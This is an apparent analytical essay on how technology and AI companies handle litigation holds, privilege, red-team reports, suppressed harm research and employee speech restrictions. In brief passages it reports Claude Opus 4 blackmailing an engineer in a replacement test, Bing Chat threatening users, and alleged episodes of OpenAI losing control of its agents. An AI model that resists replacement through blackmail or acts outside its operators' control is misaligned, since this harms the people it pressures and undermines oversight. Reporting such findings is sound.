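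Donato did not accept this. In December 2023, he called Google's wilful destruction of evidence and "bogus" privilege claims a "frontal assault on the administration of justice" (Albarazi, 2023, *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends*). He told the jurors they had seen evidence that messages were deleted "with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and that they "may infer" the missing messages would have been unfavourable to Google (The Verge, 2023, *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell*). The instruction allowed this inference but did not require it. The jurors found for Epic, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 2025, but nobody outside the jury room knows how much the instruction influenced them.

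In the search case, Mehta ordered Google to show him its hold notices and provide declarations from 20 employees about their chats. Google argued that the plaintiffs had complained too late and lost nothing important, and that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence and had not meant to deprive anyone of it. In August 2024 Mehta declined to impose sanctions because he had already found Google liable on the surviving evidence, and the requested sanctions would not have changed that finding. He did not decide whether the deletion was intentional, but he warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril".

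Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in April 2025, in the government's separate case over advertising technology. She wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but the remaining evidence had been enough to find it liable without them. In January 2025, Texas and other states also asked for sanctions over the deleted chats in their own lawsuit, according to Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*.

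The judges disagreed more about whether a remedy would change anything than about the conduct itself. Donato's jury had yet to reach a verdict, while Mehta and Brinkema were deciding their cases themselves. Mehta also noted that the antitrust claims did not require proof of intent. A claim for punitive damages over an AI system would depend on what managers knew. Deleted chats might be the only record of that, so a court could not disregard their loss as easily.

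### Running tests through counsel

A company can also try to protect a safety test from disclosure before the test begins. Its lawyers hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and state in the contract that the work will help them give legal advice. The red team reports only to the lawyers, who tell managers what they need to know. If a court accepts the arrangement, the other side in a lawsuit may get only the underlying facts.

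*Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes the limits of work-product protection in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case. The court treated the prompts and settings from an investigation of the AI system as opinion work product, the best-protected kind, because they reflected lawyers' ideas about how to question the system. But because one side planned to present the results through witnesses, the court held that it had to produce all the prompts and outputs its investigators and witnesses had used after the suit began, including the unsuccessful ones. The court reasoned that a party that supplies the "numerator" must also let its opponent see the "denominator". Prompts written by lawyers stayed protected if no testifying witness had used them.

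Suppose a developer's lawyers arrange a second biology test of its model after a claimant writes to the company. If the company wants to tell a jury that the model refused 190 of 200 questions, it should expect to hand over the ten failures as well. If it never mentions the test in court, it has a better chance of keeping the prompts and the lawyers' analysis private. The company can therefore see the result before deciding whether to rely on it, a choice it would not have with an ordinary test before release.

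### What AI developers have done

The copyright litigation over OpenAI's deleted book datasets is the closest parallel to the Google disputes. A court ordered OpenAI to produce most of the Slack discussion, which shows that an AI company can overclaim privilege much as Google did. The order doesn't show that OpenAI trained staff to make false privilege claims, and the case concerned copyright rather than AI risk.

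In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo on Sam Altman's conduct for the company's independent directors. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but the memo survived. It became an exhibit at his October 2025 deposition in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit about the company's change from a non-profit. Private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017 also came out in the lawsuit, so personal writing can also be subject to discovery.

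None of this evidence shows a company telling staff to keep AI safety risks out of writing. Google is a frontier developer and gave the 2015 training to new employees, but the emails that came to light mostly concern business deals. Its case is therefore better evidence of what a company can do than of what AI developers do about safety. The government's motion describing the 2015 orientation slide came more than six years after the slide was made, so the public record may contain little about what developers tell their staff today.

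### Tools that create more records

Some companies train people to write less, but workplace software is making it harder to avoid leaving a record. An AI notetaker can turn a phone call into a searchable transcript. Chat systems may keep conversations indefinitely, so one Google employee warned colleagues against discussing certain topics in chat rooms that "remain in perpetuity". The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI systems collect what they say.

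Chatbots also record what people ask in private. Cox and Dabdoub imagine a manager who pastes internal emails and a draft legal assessment into a consumer chatbot and asks for "our risk". The material might then be in a browser history, on a personal device or in the chatbot company's logs, where the employer's lawyers may not think to look. They advise companies to include prompts and outputs in litigation holds.

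Three recent cases show how differently such material can fare in court.

| Case | Who used the chatbot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner* | A fraud defendant, without direction from his lawyer | Neither privilege nor work-product protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | An employee suing without a lawyer | Work-product protection |
| The Krafton decision | A chief executive in a dispute over an acquisition | Court used his chats as evidence of his intent |

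Heppner already knew he was a target of a criminal investigation when he used Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff refused protection partly because Claude's users accept in its privacy policy that what they enter is not confidential.

Morrison Foerster explains that the court in Warner's case applied the test for losing work-product protection, which differs from the test for privilege. Sharing a communication with any outsider can end privilege, but work product generally loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. The court called AI platforms "tools, not persons" and did not ask whether Warner had used a confidential version of ChatGPT. The two rulings are therefore harder to reconcile on work product than on privilege, since Heppner was also preparing to defend himself.

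Krafton, a games company, was in a dispute over an earnout, an extra payment of up to $250 million that it would owe if a studio it had bought did well enough. Its chief executive asked a chatbot how to respond if the two sides could not agree. Romanek reports in *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* that the chatbot suggested a "pressure or leverage package" and the executive then set up "Project X" to renegotiate the payment or take over the studio. The chief executive admitted deleting chat logs, which damaged his credibility, but the Delaware Court of Chancery still quoted the chats at length. It found that Krafton had intentionally undermined the earnout.

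For an AI developer, Krafton is probably the most relevant of the three. A researcher who asks a chatbot about a test result is not preparing for a lawsuit or talking to a lawyer. Cox and Dabdoub recommend business licences with better confidentiality terms, but the conversation still would not involve a lawyer. If a vice-president then asks the chatbot how to justify going ahead despite the result, the log may be better evidence of the decision than any meeting minutes.

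### Three hard cases

It is generally lawful for a developer to delete all staff chats after 30 days if nobody has complained about its models and no law requires it to keep the messages. This is true even if the company chose the rule partly because it expects to face lawsuits someday, since a general worry about being sued is different from foreseeing a particular claim. The company's reasons could still matter if it later fails to suspend deletion when it should. If its general counsel wrote that the rule would "get rid of the safety arguments", a plaintiff can use that sentence to explain the failure.

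Suppose a developer automatically deletes staff messages after 30 days, and its biology model helps someone make a pathogen that makes several people ill. The developer should now expect legal claims and must suspend deletion for the staff involved. On the day of the incident, it still has the previous 30 days of messages, but each day of delay erases another day of discussion from before the harm. After a month, every message from before the incident is gone. Under Google's 24-hour setting, this would take one day.

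Above the Law's *Maybe Dont Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject To Lit Hold* (2024) also says that a company can follow its deletion procedures until it contemplates litigation. It says that what Google did after that was "not a document retention policy, it's spoliation". Donato's and Mehta's criticisms suggest that the developer should change the retention setting centrally instead of asking each engineer to decide which messages matter.

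The heaviest penalties require intent, which a judge found in a recent case against US officials. Burris, in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*, reports a September 2026 ruling about Karen Evans, a former acting head of the federal disaster agency. Evans had set messages in a Signal group to disappear after four weeks. In March 2026, after the plaintiffs had named her as a defendant, she shortened the timer, and she made no backup until late April. Judge Susan Illston found that Evans had intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the messages and ruled that they were entitled to a presumption that the lost information was unfavourable. This goes further than Donato's instruction, which only allowed jurors to draw that conclusion. A developer that left its 30-day rule running would have a better defence than Evans, but each reminder it ignored would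 weaken that defence.

The duty to preserve evidence is less clear when nobody gets hurt. If a model gives dangerous answers to a user who only reports them, the company may reasonably think no lawsuit will follow. It could then lawfully delete the messages, even though they are the best record of the near miss.

After an incident, a developer's outside lawyers might commission a red-team report on how the model's refusals failed. The company has a good argument that the report is work product if it expects legal claims and its lawyers need the report to prepare for them. That argument becomes much weaker if engineers also use the report to decide when the model can go back on sale, or if the company would have ordered it anyway.

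In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a comparable report on a data breach. Outside lawyers had commissioned a security firm to investigate the breach, but the bank already had a contract with that firm for similar services and had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. The court found that the bank would have obtained a similar report even without the prospect of litigation.

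A developer can reduce this problem by commissioning two investigations. Engineers find out what happened and fix the model, and their report is an ordinary business record. Lawyers separately assess the company's legal exposure. This is lawful if the engineers get all the facts they need. It is harder to defend if the company sends every alarming finding to the lawyers and leaves the engineers with a report containing only the conclusion that refusals need improvement. A plaintiff could still obtain the raw outputs through discovery, but she would have to work out for herself what the company's experts had already told its lawyers.

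## Avoiding, stopping or withholding research on harms

Privilege labels and deletion rules apply to completed studies. A company can also control the research itself, starting with whether to do any.

A company that never commissions a study has no result to hand over. In the hypothetical biology case, a manager might refuse to pay biologists to check the model's ten answers, so that nobody at the company learns whether those answers would help someone make a pathogen more contagious.

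Stopping a study early leaves its result less certain. If the manager had halted the refusal test after 50 questions, with two failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent, and the company could truthfully call the test inconclusive. If a company stops studies mainly when early figures look bad, the studies it finishes will make its products look safer than they are.

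Rewording a study changes what its readers learn. For example, "The model answered ten of 200 dangerous questions" might become "refusals held up across most prompts". Withholding a study keeps it inside the company with its wording unchanged. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff can usually obtain a withheld report, and often the earlier drafts of a reworded one, but there is nothing to obtain if nobody ran the study.

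### Strategic ignorance

In *The Unknowers* (2019), the sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for the ways people and organisations create, preserve or exploit gaps in knowledge, often to avoid liability. The idea is broader than wilful blindness, because a company can benefit from ignorance even if no single manager decided to stay ignorant.

Strategic ignorance is hard to prove, because a company that chose not to look for a danger resembles one that never thought of it. The best evidence is usually a message in which somebody explains why a study should not go ahead.

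Tobacco is the standard precedent. In 1954 the large American cigarette makers took out newspaper advertisements promising to support research into smoking and health. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a sign that a drug is addictive. A journal accepted his paper, but the company made him withdraw it and closed his laboratory in 1984. DeNoble told Congress about the work in 1994.

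Cigarette makers and their allies also argued that nobody knew enough to justify regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They describe the same tactic in later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The tactic works better for a company that withholds its own findings, because it can then demand evidence that it already has.

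### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The most detailed recent evidence comes from lawsuits against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. It concerns research on users of Facebook, Instagram and virtual-reality headsets, not on AI models.

The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law in October 2023. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents that it later took back, saying they were privileged. The District asked the court to let it use them, and had to describe their contents partly from memory. Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents in private and ruled for the District on this request in October 2025.

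The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarises the four documents, which are messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta already faced related federal litigation at the time. In two of the documents, researchers pass on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. In the third, researchers describe how lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. In the fourth, they recount legal advice about a presentation they planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

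A presentation to executives matters more than most documents because punitive damages depend on what senior people knew. Removing a finding from the presentation makes it harder to prove that they knew about it, and may also keep them from learning about it.

Williams rejected two of the District's arguments, including that Meta had waived its privilege through public statements. In one of these, an October 2021 interview, Meta's president of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then hid it. Williams held that the statements had not disclosed any legal advice. But she accepted that the crime-fraud exception applied. In her view, the exception covers crime, fraud and other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", and it applied to advice meant to obscure Meta's liability in a pending case. She found only probable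 cause, and did not decide whether Meta had committed any crime, fraud or misconduct.

Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Two judges in California gave that point more weight. A federal judge declined to apply the crime-fraud exception to the Meta documents in January 2026 (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*), and a state judge in Los Angeles did the same three days later.

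The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the business lobby filed in support of Meta, describes the reasoning of the federal and Los Angeles judges. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees involved, which the Chamber says Williams refused to consider. That judge found that the versions from before and after the legal advice both still existed, so nobody had irreversibly altered the evidence. The Los Angeles judge held that a company's lawyers may give privileged advice on what to research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs could still tell a jury that Meta had not published its research, but they could not see the legal advice behind that choice.

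The Chamber argues that Williams's approach would expose routine legal work, and cites the Association of Corporate Counsel guide by the three Maslon lawyers as one example of routine advice. The objection has some merit, since a lawyer who corrects an exaggerated sentence in a draft also reduces the company's liability. But in two of the four documents, the researchers reported that the lawyers wanted passages removed because investigators might use them, which is a different reason from inaccuracy.

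Williams refused to change her ruling. She said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, according to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026). In July 2026 the District's Court of Appeals turned down Meta's request to overrule her because her ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the appeal court could refuse Meta's request without agreeing with her.

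The messages are unusually direct evidence of motive, because researchers recorded litigation as the reason for the lawyers' advice and Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate. But they are second-hand accounts of what the lawyers said, and they don't establish how many studies Meta dropped. The California rulings also give the least protection when a study never begins. A plaintiff can compare two drafts of a study if the company kept both, but there are no drafts to compare if a lawyer's advice kept the study from starting.

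### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with other people, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta called off further work and did not publish the result. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms.

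The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that a Meta spokesman told reporters the method was flawed. Legal Reader quotes a fuller explanation from company spokesman Andy Stone, who called Mercury a pilot to find out whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people report the change they expect to feel. He said the pilot failed to do that, so the study did not continue.

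Expectation effects are a problem for this kind of study. In a drug trial, patients in the comparison group take a placebo without knowing it, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week away, whatever the true effect. Choosing at random who quits doesn't solve this, because only the people who quit expect to improve.

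Meta gave a similar explanation internally at the time, blaming the negative findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Some staff disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and added an unhappy face. Another compared keeping quiet to what cigarette makers had done.

Other researchers have published studies with the same weakness. Later in 2020, Meta worked with academics on much larger experiments that paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the US election. In results published in 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for six weeks scored slightly better (by 0.06 standard deviations) on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who stopped for one week. Meta's part in that work is evidence that it did not suppress every study of this kind. The publication also shows that researchers can release such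 results and let readers judge the weakness.

A plan written before the pilot would be the best evidence of Meta's motive. If it set a test for expectation effects and the pilot failed that test, Stone's account would be convincing. If Meta decided to object to expectation effects only after seeing the result, the school districts' account would look stronger. It would also help to know what Meta would have done with a favourable result. Expectation effects push such a study towards finding harm, so a finding of no harm would have been more credible, and Meta would have had good reason to publish it.

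The school districts' suit, quoted by Fast Company, also alleges that Meta never disclosed the study and "lied to Congress about what it knew". Although a failed pilot is a good reason to end a study, it is a weaker reason to omit the study from an answer to Congress.

### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research on children who use its virtual-reality headsets. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said Meta had the researchers delete the evidence. Savage said the company would not let her measure what share of children were harmed.

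Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and well-being. It also said that if anyone had deleted data about a child, they did so to comply with privacy law.

The privacy explanation is plausible, but the same law can also discourage companies from learning their users' ages. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. For a service aimed at the general public, this duty applies only when the company actually knows that the user is under 13. Meta therefore had a legitimate reason to delete a recording made without consent, but also a reason not to find out how many of its users were young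 children. The number of approved studies does not show which reason mattered more, because it could be large even if lawyers turned down the few studies that would have counted children or measured sexual contact.

### The 2026 verdicts and settlement

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties for endangering children, according to ABA Journal. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction and awarded more than $6 million, as Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports. Meta said it disagreed with the Los Angeles verdict.

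In August, days into a trial in a case brought by four states, Meta settled with most of the country's attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and that a separate one with Texas is worth more than $1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the main sum depends on whether competitors accept similar restrictions and payments. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the main settlement the same day, and Global News reports that social media companies still face thousands of other suits. Because the District joined the settlement, a higher court may never fully review Williams's reasoning.

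The states had relied heavily on Meta's own research and internal communications, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. A company that had never studied teenagers would have given them much less evidence. Executives at other companies could reasonably conclude that studying harm is expensive, even though Meta paid because of what it allegedly did to children and said about the risks.

The settlement partly addresses this problem by requiring an independent auditor with access to Meta's raw data, internal documents and communications. The auditor checks whether Meta is carrying out the agreed changes and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, officials would see more than before, but parents and outside researchers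 might not.

### Google's review of papers

The evidence about AI developers is thinner, and most of it comes from journalists and former staff rather than court papers. Google's case is the best documented. In December 2020 Reuters reported that the company had added a review of "sensitive topics" that year. The review required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics.

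Reuters also found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper concerned recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts to show people. A manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said they could promote accurate information and fairness. This change reversed the point of the passage, which goes further than the balance an editor might reasonably ask for, and the manager's message was about tone rather than accuracy.

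In the same month, Google lost Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Google had told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take its employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared a few months later, partly because some of its authors worked elsewhere. Weak scholarship is a legitimate reason to hold back a paper, but academic reviewers normally ask the authors to add missing references.

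### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft

Developers' publication rules matter because developers do so much AI research. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, including by delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The main reason seems to have been competition. In 2017 Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models, which OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. A delay meant to protect new methods is weak evidence of how a company treats findings of harm.

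Some of the other decisions the newspaper reported are harder to explain as protecting trade secrets. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The company had also reportedly blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might seem hostile. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. The risk of looking self-serving is a fair concern when comparing Gemini with a rival's model, but hardly applies when Gemini does worse. However, outsiders can't judge the study's quality without the paper or the reviewers' comments.

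WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, including to jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was also an actor in the world. OpenAI said that its economists do rigorous work and that it had widened the scope of their research.

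Kwon's message can be read as a decision to focus limited staff time on remedies, or as a warning against publishing bad news. The public evidence shows that some of the people best placed to judge were worried about the direction of the work, and that one of them gave that worry as a reason for leaving. It does not include a finished study that OpenAI suppressed.

Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat is even weaker evidence. After the chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations and explained in blog posts that very long ones could confuse the chatbot. It did not publish a report on the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour. Casper and colleagues think such a report would have helped other researchers a great deal, and infer that publishing it was not in Microsoft's public relations interest. They may be right, but few companies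 publish a full report on a product failure unless a law or a customer requires it, so the lack of one doesn't show that Microsoft wrote a report and withheld it.

### Innocent explanations and published findings

Companies have good reasons to keep some research private, but each reason justifies withholding only part of a study. In the biology case, a developer should not publish the ten answers, because they might help someone make a weapon. It can still publish the 5 per cent failure rate and give the answers to a government laboratory in confidence. A trade secret might justify leaving out how engineers trained the model to refuse, but a competitor learns very little from how often the refusals failed.

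Weak methods are a harder explanation to assess from outside. The developer could correctly say that its failure rate means little until biologists have checked the answers. The explanation is probably sincere if the developer then hires biologists to check them. But if it repeats the objection a year later without having hired anyone, it is relying on uncertainty that it could have resolved.

The most common reason companies give for not doing a study is limited staff, and it is usually true. Every research team has more ideas than time, so one missing study is almost no evidence that a company was avoiding research on harms. A pattern would be stronger evidence, for instance if a company regularly found time to measure the benefits of its products but cancelled most of its studies of their harms.

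Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. In May 2025, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model read fictional emails saying that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of trials. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which amounts to more than a million people. OpenAI released the figure while it was being sued by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide, who could use it against the company.

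OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in is a 2026 example, but it is weaker evidence of openness. The attack had an outside victim, so the company could hardly have kept it secret, and California alleges that OpenAI withheld details of other episodes in which it lost control of its agents. The blackmail and suicide figures are stronger evidence because no outsider could have produced them. Neither company published its figures with a list of the studies it had cancelled or withheld, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the unwelcome findings these were.

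## What staff may say in public

If a company withholds a study, the people who ran it still know what they found. Three kinds of limit affect whether they tell anyone outside the company. Message guidance is what a communications team tells staff to say or avoid saying in interviews, talks and posts. A confidentiality duty forbids staff to disclose the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company.

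Journalists often confuse confidentiality with non-disparagement. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, uses "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) for a clause at Google DeepMind that bans criticism. Suppose the researcher in the biology case leaves her company and says that its published refusal rate of 95 per cent is too low for a model with so much knowledge of biology. She has probably broken a non-disparagement clause, although she has revealed nothing that wasn't already public. If she says instead that two engineers wanted to postpone the launch and that managers were right to overrule them, she has broken her duty of confidentiality, even though she has praised the company.

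She might also say that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. That would normally break neither promise, because it reveals no secret and doesn't single out her old employer. The communications team might have asked her not to say it while she worked there, but its guidance stopped applying when she left.

| Limit | What it forbids | How long it usually lasts | How a company enforces it |
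|---|---|---|---|
| Message guidance | Departing from approved subjects or wording | Until the person leaves | Refusing permission for talks and interviews, or discipline |
| Confidentiality duty | Disclosing non-public information, even if it flatters the company | Often for as long as the information stays secret | Dismissal, a court order or a claim for damages |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, often even if it is true and uses only public facts | As long as the contract provides, sometimes for life | A lawsuit, or loss of money or shares if the contract allows it |

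### Message guidance at Google DeepMind

Companies rarely publish their guidance on public messaging, so most accounts of it come from people who used to write it. Dex Hunter-Torricke spent 15 years in communications for technology companies and helped DeepMind shape its public messaging after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In late 2025 he announced that he had left to work on reining in the industry. He told TIME that he had "only told half the story."

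Hunter-Torricke's time at DeepMind therefore falls within a period of about three years. His remark describes what he chose to emphasise as a communications executive, not an order telling researchers to avoid a subject. He now campaigns against the companies he used to promote, so he has some reason to stress how one-sided his old work was.

Amanda Carl Pratt, who ran corporate and strategic communications at DeepMind, described the team's aims more favourably in Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025). She wanted to maintain DeepMind's lead in science and help people understand artificial general intelligence (AGI), including how to build it responsibly. Her main worry was hype. A team with these aims could keep human extinction out of most interviews without banning the subject, by choosing which researchers to put forward and what to brief them on.

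DeepMind did discuss AI risk in some of its publications. In April 2025 it released a 145-page safety paper which, Fortune (2025) reported, said human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and discussed risks that "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs in the Public Citizen suit later quoted that phrase against Google. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, had signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In August, Fortune (2026) reported her warning that the odds of extinction are not zero.

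These examples show that there was no complete ban at the time, but there could still have been a narrower one. Specialists are the main readers of a 145-page paper, and Ibrahim is a senior executive whom the company trusts to speak for it. Neither case shows what would happen if an ordinary engineer wanted to tell a newspaper that the company's work might kill everyone. The guidance itself would show that, especially if it included a date and a list of recipients.

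Anthropic's staff were much blunter in September 2026. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the company, which said that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

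Hubinger's second statement is more revealing for this comparison because it criticizes the company for having no plan, whereas a probability of extinction is an opinion about a technology. An employee under a strict non-disparagement clause would be taking a risk by posting it. But many people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, while others called it a blunder. If it was a blunder, it suggests that a team leader could publish such a view without approval, but if it was marketing, outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about how free other employees were to speak.

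On 14 September Ibrahim, a former DeepMind employee, also warned that AI could "kill all humans", as CNA reported in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). She had spoken about extinction a month earlier while still in her job, and two people are too few to show that Anthropic lets its staff say such things while DeepMind staff have to leave first.

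A communications team has good reason to be careful with numerical estimates of AI risk. Axios notes that a researcher may use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while most people hear it as they would a one in ten chance of a plane crashing. Asking researchers to explain how they reached such a number helps the public, but asking them to leave it out may keep the public from learning that the people building the technology are worried.

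### OpenAI's exit agreements

Non-disparagement clauses became a public issue in AI in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreements OpenAI gave to departing staff. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Staff could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they refused to sign or broke the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity.

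The equity made the agreement much stronger than an ordinary promise. A company usually has to sue and prove its case to get damages for a broken promise, but OpenAI's documents would have let it cancel the equity first, leaving the former employee to find a lawyer and challenge the decision.

The secrecy term also misled outsiders. If a safety researcher left and said nothing, people could reasonably assume she had no serious complaint. They would have read her silence differently if they had known that speaking could cost her most of her savings, but the agreement forbade her to tell them.

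Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some of them signed by Altman. Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove he knew about the provision. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promises were mutual.

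Confidentiality duties remained after the release. The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' risks (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

### The dispute over DeepMind's older contracts

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some of DeepMind's London staff have contracts that bar them for life from criticising Google. The newspaper had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). One contract shows that the clause exists but not how many people it covers, and Google has not disclosed that number.

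OpenAI had presented its agreement to employees who were leaving. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many DeepMind employees accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job. New employees have little reason to think hard about what they might want to say about the company years later.

The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected to Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel, known as Project Nimbus, and to an April 2026 agreement that gave the Pentagon access to Google's AI. She formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who left AI companies because they feared AI might turn against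 humanity. Her case therefore shows how the clause affects criticism of Google's customers and contracts. It is weaker evidence about suppressed safety findings, although a ban on criticism would cover those too.

Liguori spoke despite the clause. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been ready to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". A lifetime clause lets an employer threaten someone with a lawsuit decades after dismissing them, when it can do little more to them through the job.

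After she spoke out, other British employees checked their contracts and found similar terms. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. They want Google to remove the clause from contracts already signed.

A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the clause against former employees, and Google has rewritten its contracts for new recruits. A spokesperson told the Post that Google has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and the company points to internal channels for raising concerns. Liguori says that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and that Google deleted links she had posted to articles containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

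According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the new contracts leave out only the section that extended the ban beyond employment. Current staff therefore still seem to be under a ban, whichever contract they signed. They also have the most recent knowledge of DeepMind's models. Google's promise not to enforce the old clause helps them only after they leave.

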